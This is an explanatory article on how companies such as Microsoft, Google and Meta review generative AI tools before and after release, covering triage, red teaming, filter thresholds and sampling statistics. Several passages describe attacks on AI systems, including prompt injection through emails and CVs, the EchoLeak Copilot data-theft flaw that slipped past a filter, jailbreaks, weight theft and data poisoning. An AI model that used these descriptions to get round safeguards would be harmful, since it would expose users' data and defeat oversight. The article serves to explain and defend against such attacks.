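# Internal review of generative AI tools and its use as a basis for common practices in secure AI development

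## What is an internal review of a generative AI tool, and what does secure development mean?

An internal review of a generative AI tool is a company's own examination of an AI model or product, before and after release. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code using patterns learned from large collections of data. Engineers usually carry out the review with security staff, lawyers, privacy specialists and policy staff. The reviewers can release the tool, release it with conditions, delay it, or refuse it.

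Conditions are often practical. Microsoft's *Operate a responsible generative AI solution*, a training page for developers, recommends opening a new tool to a restricted group of users first, planning how to return it to an earlier state, and building in a way to block harmful responses or abusive users. A delay gives the developer time to fix a fault and resubmit the tool. Reviewers may refuse even a well-built tool if AI is the wrong solution to the problem.

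The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook for organisations that manage AI risk. Its *Manage* chapter lists four responses to a risk: reduce it, transfer it (through insurance or a contract, for example), avoid it, or accept it. Residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards, and NIST advises organisations to record it and tell the system's buyers about it. Hardly any tool has zero residual risk, so releasing one nearly always means accepting some risk, partly on behalf of people who took no part in the review. Sign-off is the recorded approval by an authorised person or group.

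Most public accounts of these reviews come from the companies that run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models. They know even less about systems that companies use only internally.

### What reviewers examine

Reviewers may assess a model, a platform service, an application, or a change to a product that people already use. A model is the trained AI system itself, such as GPT-5. A platform service lets other developers build their own applications on a model. An application such as ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other software. A change may be a newer model, a new source of data, or permission for the tool to take actions it could previously only suggest.

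The distinction matters because a safe model can become part of an unsafe product. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* gives the example of an assistant that reads an email, summarises it and drafts a reply with a suggested meeting time. The model may do well in every test, summarising accurately and refusing criminal requests, but on its own it can only produce text. Once the product team connects it to a mailbox and a calendar, its mistakes can affect more than the text it writes. In one of Google's examples, the assistant enters an appointment with directions to the wrong address. Strangers can also now reach the model by email, which makes prompt injection possible, where a sender hides instructions in a message and the assistant follows them.

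Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract an organisation's data by sending a single email. The recipient did not have to click on anything, and the attack got past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch such attempts. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A review of the model alone could not have settled whether the product was safe, because the danger came from combining the model with private data and outside messages. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says more generally that tests of individual models work less well once an application combines several models with tools and outside services.

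Approval of a generative AI tool does not automatically cover later versions of it. Developers can often replace the model in an AI application without changing the rest of the code, and Google warns that the new model may not have been adequately tested.

### Two meanings of "secure"

People use the word "secure" for AI in a narrow and a loose sense. In the narrow sense, which comes from cybersecurity, a system is secure if attackers cannot steal it, corrupt it or take control of it. In the loose sense, a system is secure if it does not harm people, whether through its own errors or through misuse. Specialists usually call this second sense safety.

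Attacks that matter in the narrow sense include prompt injection and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The weights are worth stealing because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. A thief can copy the files or, as Google notes, send the model many queries and try to reconstruct the weights from its answers. Attackers can also poison the training data. An insider might deliberately mislabel images that will train an abuse detector, or an outsider might plant false material on web pages that a developer will later collect.

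*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows that something went wrong. But Eve can alter the message on purpose and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that nobody can produce without a secret key. Similarly, reviewers' tests that catch accidents may give no protection against an opponent who knows about them.

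Misuse does not fit this scheme well. Lin and colleagues count tricking a model past its safety filters as a security failure. But a user who gets a convincing scam letter just by asking for one has not bypassed any safeguard.

The main public documents on secure AI development use the narrow sense. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's guidance for AI developers, covers only cybersecurity and leaves privacy, intellectual property and bias to other parts of an organisation's risk management. British and American cyber agencies also kept to cybersecurity in their 2023 guidelines. In January, ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, announced EN 304 223, a European standard on securing AI. According to its scope note in the Estonian catalogue EVS (2025), the standard also treats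 AI security as a branch of cybersecurity.

Company reviews usually cover both security and safety, because the company has one release to approve and a failure of one kind often leads to the other. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue that security is often a precondition for safety, since a car with excellent driving software is still dangerous if a hacker can steer it. A safety flaw can also create a security problem, as when propagandists exploit a model's predictable bias. Sometimes the two aims conflict. Openness about how a model works, for example, can help both the people who debug it and the people who attack it. Somebody has to weigh that trade-off, and departments that approve releases separately may never notice it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers security and safety in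 a single risk framework, and Microsoft keeps one internal catalogue for security, privacy and psychosocial risks.

One review can cover both, but Qi and colleagues point out that the two call for different expertise and methods, which is a large part of the case for cross-disciplinary review.

### Where in development a review can intervene

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages: data collection and curation, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after release. The stages overlap, and different companies may carry out different ones. Reviewers can change almost anything early on, when they have little evidence about how the tool will behave, but changes are harder to make by the time they have plenty of evidence.

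When a developer selects data, reviewers can ask where it came from, whether the company has the right to use it, whether it contains personal details, and whether anyone could have tampered with it. Mistakes at this stage have lasting effects. For example, Google warns that a company that trains a model on data without permission may later have to retrain or retire it.

During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reviewers can do little about the model's behaviour at this stage, but they can check who has access to the weights, whether the software libraries come from trusted sources, and whether the team records every dataset and tool it uses. If the developer later discovers an intruder in its training computers, that record shows which models it can no longer trust.

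Post-training makes the raw model useful, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate training and testing until the results meet their specification, so reviewers who find a harmful behaviour can still send the model back for more training.

System integration adds the filters, tools and permissions. At this level, a reviewer could insist that the email assistant be allowed to draft replies but not send them. Google recommends testing the entire application at this level because tests are most effective there.

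The form of release affects how much control a company keeps over a model after deployment. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can limit access, filter requests and replace the model with a corrected version. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Reviewers therefore have to raise any serious doubts about such a model before publication.

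After release, the company collects complaints, monitors performance and issues updates. Some tools get worse even when their software stays the same. A spam filter, for example, loses accuracy as people change the way they write. Fixing a model may take weeks or months of gathering new data and retraining, so in the meantime developers often intercept problematic requests and return a standard refusal. ETSI adds a further phase at the end of a system's life, when the owner has to dispose of the model and its data securely. NIST also advises organisations to manage risk continuously throughout a system's life, so a single review meeting before launch is not enough.

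### Why ordinary software review is not enough

Much of ordinary software review applies to AI products, which still need access controls, network security and checks on third-party code. But reviewers cannot assume, as they do with ordinary software, that they can tell what a program will do by reading it and then confirm this with a fixed test.

A conventional unit test gives a piece of code a known input and checks for one correct output. A generative model may answer the same question differently each time, so an error may not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it. Google suggests testing whether behaviour stays within an acceptable range, using known attacks and random strings of text as inputs. Such tests easily miss rare failures. Suppose a tool fails once in 1,000 uses and each run is independent. The chance that 100 trials miss the failure is 0.999 to the power of 100, or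 about 90 per cent. Reviewers would need some 3,000 trials to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. At a million uses a day, the tool would fail about 1,000 times daily.

Developers write the code that defines a model's structure, but the model's behaviour depends on its weights, which take their final values only at the end of training and are too numerous for anyone to read. This changes what fixes reviewers can demand. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which someone types a command into a form field meant for data. Programmers learned to mark the field as data so that the database never runs its contents as a command.

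Language models do not separate data from instructions. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides the sentence "approve this CV" in a document, a screening tool may therefore act on it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it very possible that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection, and he advises them to restrict what the tool can do even when an attack succeeds. Reviewers have grounds to refuse a tool if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, because, he writes, such a system may not be a good use for a language model.

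Generative tools also have open-ended uses. Reviewers can list the ways a payroll program might go wrong because it only calculates pay, but people bring all kinds of requests to a general assistant. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health-related conversations with its Copilot assistant involved someone assessing personal symptoms. Developers cannot anticipate and test every such use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that test results from before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform or what risks it will pose in the real world. The review therefore includes monitoring after release.

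### From best practice to law

Norms for secure AI development differ in how strongly they bind a company. A best practice, the least binding, is a way of working that experts recommend but nobody has to follow. A guideline is a set of such recommendations published by a public body or industry group. It carries more authority but is still optional. NIST, for example, lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions in its playbook as they like.

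A standard is an agreed document with requirements precise enough for someone to check whether a company meets them. Advice can become a standard. EN 304 223, for example, builds on the 2023 government guidelines and a British code of practice, as the trade association techUK explains in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI first published the text as a technical specification and then made it a European Standard, with 13 principles that run from design to end of life. A standard is not binding by itself, and the Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation behind it. Companies may still adopt a standard because a customer's contract requires it.

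In certification, an outside body examines a company or product against a standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The company can lose the certificate if it stops complying, even if it applied voluntarily. The standard must contain requirements that an examiner can check, because nobody can pass or fail on advice to "consider" a measure.

Law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a public authority or a court can enforce it. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026, most AI risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and enforcement of the European Union's AI Act has since begun.

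## Who takes part in a review, and how does a case move through it?

Large AI companies review too many releases to study each one closely. Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Over the same period, the company took in more than 450 cases, about nine a week, under its Sensitive Uses programme, which covers AI that could seriously affect people's lives. The load is growing quickly. In 2024, teams submitted some 1,300 generative AI cases, about 25 a week, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

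Specialist testers are scarce too. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. Even if every operation examined a different release, the team would reach only about one case in 25. Microsoft therefore depends on triage, sorting cases by risk at the start and giving the riskier ones a fuller review. Mistakes in triage are hard to correct later because a dangerous product rated low-risk gets less of the scrutiny that would reveal the error.

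### How Microsoft sorts its cases

Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an AI agent, in 2026. An agent uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps, such as scheduling a meeting and emailing the participants. Microsoft has described its review of Cowork in outline, and the other steps given here come from its general account of the review procedure.

A product team begins by answering a few questions about what it is building. Software uses the answers to put the case in a risk category and send the team the requirements that apply. The questions are factual, so an engineer with no training in AI risk can answer them without judging how dangerous the product is. Microsoft has also added quality checks on whether each assessment suits the release, though it gives no figure for how often they change the result.

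Some of the screening questions come from law. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. Microsoft wrote questions for its engineering teams to find out whether any existing systems might fall under a ban. Experts read the answers and contacted teams whose replies were unclear. Teams working on new systems now answer the same questions in the company's internal review tool.

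The requirements come from the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. The company wrote the first version in 2019, published a revised one in 2022, and has now rewritten it with the help of more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses.

The Standard separates core requirements from scenario requirements. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service and application. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or likely uses call for extra assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, for example to agents, the most capable models, or chatbots that remember a user between conversations. Developers of such chatbots must keep them from behaving too much like humans, help users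 avoid emotional entanglement, and give young people additional protection. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the split lets the company revise the scenario requirements as capabilities and risks change, while the core requirements always apply.

A case also needs a Sensitive Uses review if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could have any of these effects:

- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare
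- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a system that warns factory workers of danger
- a restriction of people's human rights, as with camera software in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble

Because the test includes foreseeable misuse, a team cannot avoid review by citing good intentions. The three criteria describe effects on people and do not mention any particular technology, but Microsoft says Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities and does not name the criterion it met. More than 30 per cent of the year's Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomy, so reviewers seem to treat the ability to act on a user's behalf as a reason for concern in itself.

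Nearly 30 per cent of the cases were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth for financial services. Some uses never reach this stage, because Microsoft keeps a list of restricted uses that cannot go ahead.

### From risk assessment to follow-up

Once the product team has its requirements, it lists the ways the system could cause harm. For agents, Microsoft has developed its own form of threat modelling, in which engineers work out who might attack a system and how. They consider, for example, whether an attacker could plant false information in the agent's memory or get it to acquire permissions it should not have. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified these main risks for Cowork: prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable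 work.

Product teams run the basic tests. Central teams add further tests for generative AI, for more capable general-purpose models and for Sensitive Uses. This division makes sense because the product team knows its own software best, and the central testers have seen the ways many other products failed and have no launch date of their own to meet. For Cowork, the product team designed custom tests of the main risks. Microsoft reports that these showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it gives no figures and does not say what the result was compared with.

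The team also required Cowork to ask the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions, and limited it to the data and functions the user can access. These safeguards reduce the damage from a successful prompt injection but do not eliminate it. If an employee can open confidential files, so can the agent, and a broad initial instruction may remove the need for some later approvals.

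Experts from outside the product team then review the evidence before release. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* explains that these reviewers look at how the team identified, measured and reduced the risks, and at the results of testing, threat modelling and red teaming. The company centralised this step when it began adding Copilot to many of its products, so that every release would meet the same standard and teams would not each invent their own procedure.

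A Sensitive Uses review ends with case-specific requirements that often go beyond the Standard. Microsoft gives the example of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. The main worry was that a draft might contain something not in the radiologist's findings. In response to the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record without the radiologist's review and sign-off.

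Approval often covers only a limited release at first. Cowork entered an early-access programme in March 2026 and became generally available in June. Smart Impression began with a private trial in which more than 100 radiologists produced 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These rates measure usefulness more than accuracy, since a radiologist who trusts the tool too much will also accept its drafts. Microsoft acknowledges that reviews of health products often have to address such over-reliance.

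After release, product teams monitor the system and outsiders can report faults. Microsoft says its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The company has written response plans for 13 kinds of incident, and it uses what it learns from incidents to adjust its safeguards and the Standard.

### Who does the work

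The product team does most of the work in a review. Its members answer the questions, run the basic tests, build the safeguards and write the documentation. "Champions", employees in the product groups who know the Standard well, help them prepare. A lead in each division keeps the process running and reports to a corporate vice president, who is accountable for the division's compliance.

The Office of Responsible AI works across the whole company. It advises teams on legal requirements, defines who is responsible for what, and runs the Sensitive Uses programme. It also issues early guidance on new capabilities that no rule covers yet, and some of this guidance later becomes policy.

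The Responsible AI Council, made up of vice presidents from across the business, sits above it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council, which meets every quarter. A committee of the board of directors also receives regular reports. Roughly 600 generative AI cases arrive between council meetings, so the council and the committee can't examine ordinary releases and can only oversee whether the review system works.

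The Sensitive Uses team includes people with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, law, public policy, international relations, data science, social science and user research. For difficult cases it can call on a panel with further expertise in human rights, privacy and security.

Each profession tends to notice different problems. Engineers know how a system works and which fixes are feasible. Security staff ask what an attacker would do with it. Lawyers establish which rules apply and whether a use is illegal, and privacy specialists ask what personal data the system needs, who can see it and how long the company keeps it. Policy staff compare a case with earlier ones and write a rule if a problem keeps recurring. User researchers find out how people use a product, which may differ from what its designers expected.

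Some products need knowledge that none of these people have. Microsoft had more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluate Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions using a person's own health records. One risk was that users leave out details they do not realise are important. Someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which a doctor would want to know about because of the danger of a blood clot. A factually correct answer could then falsely reassure that person, so the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

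Professional aims can also conflict. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, describing a "give and take" between privacy, AI governance and the protection of young people. For example, a company has to know which users are children to protect them, and that may mean collecting information its privacy staff would rather not hold.

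Security and privacy specialists may disagree about how much to keep in logs, the records of what a system has done. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that Microsoft's customers rely on. Microsoft's investigators could check whether anyone had harmed customers this way only because the company had kept a second, more detailed set of records. They searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence that anyone had. However, detailed records of what people do at work are sensitive. Microsoft calls its monitoring "privacy-reviewed" but does not explain how reviewers decide how much to keep.

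The sharpest conflict is often between reviewers and the product team, which wants to launch. A reviewer who asks for another month of testing visibly delays colleagues' work to prevent an accident that might never have happened anyway.

### How other companies divide the task

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate review tracks for models and applications. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications that use those models go through a company-wide launch system, risk reviews by central experts, and several forums for applications.

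The Chrome browser is one such application. Google has begun to let its Gemini model carry out tasks on websites for the user, so someone must decide what the model may do when the user is logged in to a bank. Google added a second AI model that checks each proposed action against what the user asked for and can block it. The user also has to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

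Because there are two tracks, experts in dangerous model capabilities do not have to review every product launch. But the people who approve a model cannot foresee every product that will use it, and product reviewers need to know what weaknesses the model reviewers found. Google does not explain how that information passes between its forums. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The council advises on long-term risks and opportunities and does not decide on individual launches.

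IBM relies more on people for triage. Its *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* describes "focal points" in each business unit, employees who assess proposed uses of AI, reduce the risks where they can, and forward projects to a central AI Ethics Board. IBM says its AI ethics leader and its chief privacy and trust officer co-chaired the board. A committee of senior executives oversaw the board and helped set how much risk the company would tolerate. IBM now refers to a Responsible Technology Board.

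A focal point can notice a problem that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. But two focal points may judge the same project differently, whereas software gives the same result for the same answers. Focal points work in the business unit whose projects they assess, so they know its customers and technology well but may find it awkward to delay a colleague's project.

Adobe, which makes image and design software, also has an ethics board and reserves it for a minority of cases. According to Adobe (2024), product teams submit an assessment to the AI ethics team at the planning stage, and the teams work on the risks together. The board "may conduct a final review" before a feature goes to a small group of business customers and then, typically, to a public trial. Most products raise no major ethical concern, according to an article from inside the company in Fast Company Middle East.

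Adobe designed the assessment to find features that could perpetuate harmful bias and stereotypes, a sensible priority for a company whose tools generate pictures of people. It would be a poor way to sort cases by security risk, because an unbiased feature may still be easy to hack. A company that triages with an ethics questionnaire needs to add security questions or run a separate security review.

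Companies have also tried external boards. According to the Responsible AI Institute, Google set up an external council in 2019 to advise on its AI projects and disbanded it within a week, after public criticism of its membership and lack of transparency. An internal board is easier to run because its members can see confidential plans and follow a product for months. But their careers depend on the company whose products they may have to criticise. Adobe tries to reduce that problem by also having its board protect ethical whistleblowers.

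### Who can stop a release

A review can be compulsory without giving the reviewers a veto. Google DeepMind's forum approves model releases, so presumably it can also withhold approval. IBM described its board as part of a central review and decision-making process. At Adobe, board members can ask questions and suggest improvements to a product, which sounds closer to advice.

Microsoft's position is less clear. Its rules forbid restricted uses outright, and its Sensitive Uses team issues requirements that product teams are expected to meet. But the company does not say who refuses a release if a team falls short, or whether a vice president can overrule the reviewers. This matters because a vice president responsible for a division's compliance may also be responsible for its products.

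In describing their review procedures, none of these companies reports how many releases reviewers refused. Microsoft reports how many cases enter its process, but not how many it delayed, changed or turned down. It also does not say how many cases fall into each risk category, how long a review takes, or whether the 2,500 include the Sensitive Uses cases. Google's description of its forums contains no case counts.

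A refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret. A rate close to zero could mean that reviewers approve everything, that they solve problems so early that refusal is rarely necessary, or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them. More informative measures would be how often a review changed a product and how many later incidents involved products that triage had marked as low-risk.

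### Should software do the reviewing?

Microsoft uses software to sort cases, but experts still review the releases. Meta, which owns Facebook, has gone further with automation. But it has less freedom than most companies to drop reviews, because it reached a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The settlement requires independent audits every two years until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

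Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and an update could not reach users until risk assessors had approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. People still review some projects, for example if the risks are new or the team wants more advice, but no longer by default. The privacy staff may also have lost the authority to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human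 oversight*, which cites an earlier report in The Information.

Meta disputed this account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Sherman told IAPP, though he confirmed that the questionnaire and the instant decisions were part of the plan. He said the system applies rules that people have written in advance, such as rules for deleting data, and sends a case to a person if it finds a problem or the rules do not cover it. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a decision. If an expert writes a rule and software applies it to a thousand products, a person has chosen the rule, but nobody has considered whether it suits each product.

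They also differed about scope. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, but documents seen by Allyn and Bond showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Sherman's own list of the first areas to be covered included youth protection and AI governance. Both accounts could be true if Meta automates routine cases within sensitive areas, but then much depends on how it recognises a routine case. Users in the European Union may see less change, because Meta's Irish headquarters will keep control of product decisions for the EU.

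In autumn 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. According to an internal memo, automation had reduced the need for them, though Radical Compliance cautioned that this did not necessarily mean AI. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, has since written in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI does a first pass in most cases and experts double-check for accuracy. The AI fills in forms, finds the relevant requirements, and looks for problems in proposals and code. Protti wants manual processes to become "the fallback — not the default".

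The first argument for automation is volume. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year across all its products, and even 20,000 would mean nearly 400 a week. Experts used to spend hours collecting information before a review could begin. Software can check every proposal against hundreds of data protection laws, apply each rule consistently, and warn engineers of faults while they are still writing the code, when faults are easier to fix. Automation also leaves experts more time for unusual cases. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, but with human checks on it.

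Critics worry most about giving the decision to people who want to launch the product. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they release products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. An automated system depends on the answers it receives, so a careless or optimistic description of a product can lead to an approval that looks well founded. One employee close to the process said human reviewers "provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong", and they can ask about things the form does not mention.

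If Meta had 20,000 reviews a year and automated 90 per cent of them, people would have to do 2,000, or about 38 a week, which is manageable. But if the system wrongly cleared 1 per cent of the other 18,000, it would let through 180 faulty products or updates a year. Meta says it audits the automated decisions, but Protti gives no error rate for the new system or the old one to support his claim that reviews have become more accurate.

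Automation is easiest to defend for requirements that experts have already worked out, such as how soon a product must delete certain data, because people forget them and a computer can check them every time. There is no rule to apply to harms that nobody has seen before, so automating their review is much harder to defend. Meta's procedure has an exception for new risks, but according to Allyn and Bond, the product team now decides whether to ask for a human review. A company could test how well this works by sending a random sample of its supposedly low-risk cases to experts who have not seen the automated result, and publishing how often the experts disagree with it.

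## What do reviewers test and decide for a single tool?

Microsoft has described one review from the training data to the finished product. It covers two image generators, MAI-Image-1 (released in autumn 2025) and MAI-Image-2 (released in March 2026), which turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture.

### Choosing the risks

The development teams first named the main risks: explicit violence, nudity, and images that raise child safety concerns. The list is short partly because these models only make pictures. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, Microsoft also had to consider cyber misuse and the risks of agents.

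The list matters because testers mostly look for the harms on it. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), a short public description of the model and its tests, common risks of image generators also include depictions of public figures and copies of trademarked or other protected material, neither of which is among the three main risks. A fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe contains no violence, nudity or children, so filters for those would not catch it. Microsoft's red team tested MAI-Image-2 for eight categories of harm. The company does not name them, but they may have included depictions of public figures.

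### Filtering the training data

The first safeguard was to remove harmful pictures before training, since a model trained on few realistic examples of something is less likely to reproduce it well. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) reports a training set of more than a billion images, some licensed and others collected from public web pages. That is too many to check by hand, so Microsoft used classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to find the sensitive ones.

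Even a good filter misses some harmful images at this scale. If one image in 10,000 were harmful, a billion images would contain 100,000 harmful ones, and a filter that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 1,000. A model can also combine harmless things into a harmful picture. For example, it might generate a massacre from what it learned from images of soldiers, fields and red paint, even if its training data included no pictures of massacres.

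Microsoft does not publish how many images it removed or how often its filter was wrong. It addresses illegal content in one sentence of the data summary, stating that it follows applicable laws and best practices. *MAI-Image-2* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The part on data processing, which includes the sentence on illegal content, scored 26 per cent for usefulness. These grades apply to the document, and the filter may be better or worse.

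### Five rounds of tests

Microsoft evaluated MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

1. Testers ran the raw model without any external filters. They gave it hostile prompts, including jailbreaks in coded or unusual wording, and it produced some harmful images, as nearly all image generators do in that state.
2. The team switched on classifiers that check both the prompt and the finished picture. A "prompt enhancer" also rewrote each request into a form that the model handles better. Microsoft reports that the filters performed well but left some difficult cases.
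3. Testers tried the filtered system on the company's own collection of hostile prompts. A small share of the pictures needed a closer look. Most of these were mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors to deal with them.
4. The team then tested the improved filters on a public benchmarking platform. The filters blocked further images, and Microsoft describes the remaining cases as highly ambiguous.
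5. A separate review of child safety found that the model could put children in a picture when the prompt only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive.

Testing the raw model shows how much the tool's safety depends on its filters, which matters if an attacker bypasses them. The public benchmark was useful because it provided prompts that the team had not used to make repairs. A team that adds detectors until it passes its own tests may have fixed only the problems in those tests.

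Microsoft gives no failure rate for any of the five steps, so an outsider cannot tell whether the "small subset" in the third step was 2 or 50 images per thousand.

### Accepting more false alarms

The change in the fifth step was a decision about whose interests should come first. A classifier typically scores each picture on how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful pictures but also more harmless ones.

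Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, that a million requests include 100 harmful ones. At the original threshold, the filter stops 90 of these and blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. At the lower threshold, it stops 99 but blocks 1 per cent of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. Lowering the threshold therefore prevents nine more harmful pictures but blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests, such as one for a birthday invitation.

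Tests can supply these numbers, but the company must decide how many refused invitations to tolerate to prevent one abusive image. Microsoft judged the additional false alarms appropriate because the possible harm to children was so serious, but it does not say how many there were.

Microsoft's *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* describes using PhotoDNA, software that recognises copies of known abuse images, to check what people upload to Bing Image Creator. A newly generated picture has no known original to match, so the company still needs a classifier that assesses the content.

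### What a sample of 2,000 images can show

MAI-Image-2 used the same basic filters as its predecessor. People looked through more than 2,000 images it had produced during private benchmarking and found a very small number that might be harmful, all ambiguous. Microsoft's example is a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Such images appeared only sporadically in further tests, and the filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. The reviewers rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards.

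How much can 2,000 images establish? Take the best possible result, in which the reviewers find no failures at all in 2,000 random and representative trials. If p is the true failure rate, the chance that all 2,000 go well is (1 − p)^2000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

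The solution, p ≈ 0.0015 or 0.15 per cent, is the 95 per cent upper bound. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, gives almost the same answer (3/2,000 = 0.0015).

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the sample cannot rule out 0.15 per cent, which would mean 1,500 failures in a million uses. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, reviewers would need about three million trials without a failure. People cannot review that many pictures, which is one reason companies use automated judges, though these also make mistakes.

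Microsoft's result was slightly worse than this ideal case, because its reviewers found a few doubtful images, though the company does not say how many. If they had counted three as failures, the observed rate would be 0.15 per cent and the upper bound about 0.39 per cent, or 3,900 in a million uses. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an image of a crying child with a toy counts as a failure. Reviewers should decide that before they see the images, or they may be tempted to excuse the doubtful ones.

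The images also came from benchmark prompts, which may be more or less likely to produce harmful images than the public's prompts. The arithmetic cannot correct for that difference. If testers generate several images from each prompt, the results are not independent, and testers learn less from 2,000 images than they would from images from 2,000 different prompts.

### Red teaming and release

Microsoft could also learn little from a random sample about people who are trying to get a harmful picture, so its AI Red Team imitated attackers of different skill levels, from people who simply ask to people with advanced methods. The team reported the weaknesses it found, the developers fixed them, and the team tried again. After several rounds, the number of findings had fallen "significantly", and the remaining ones generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

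Microsoft thus released the model knowing that a determined user could still defeat its safeguards. That may well have been reasonable, since image generators without such weaknesses may not exist. But someone who read only about the 2,000 images would get a more favorable impression of those safeguards. Red teaming shows that a failure is possible, while random sampling estimates how often it happens.

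The team had less than three weeks to test the finished model before release, because training ended in March 2026 and the release date was 19 March. The team may have tested earlier versions, but each further round of training could have changed the results.

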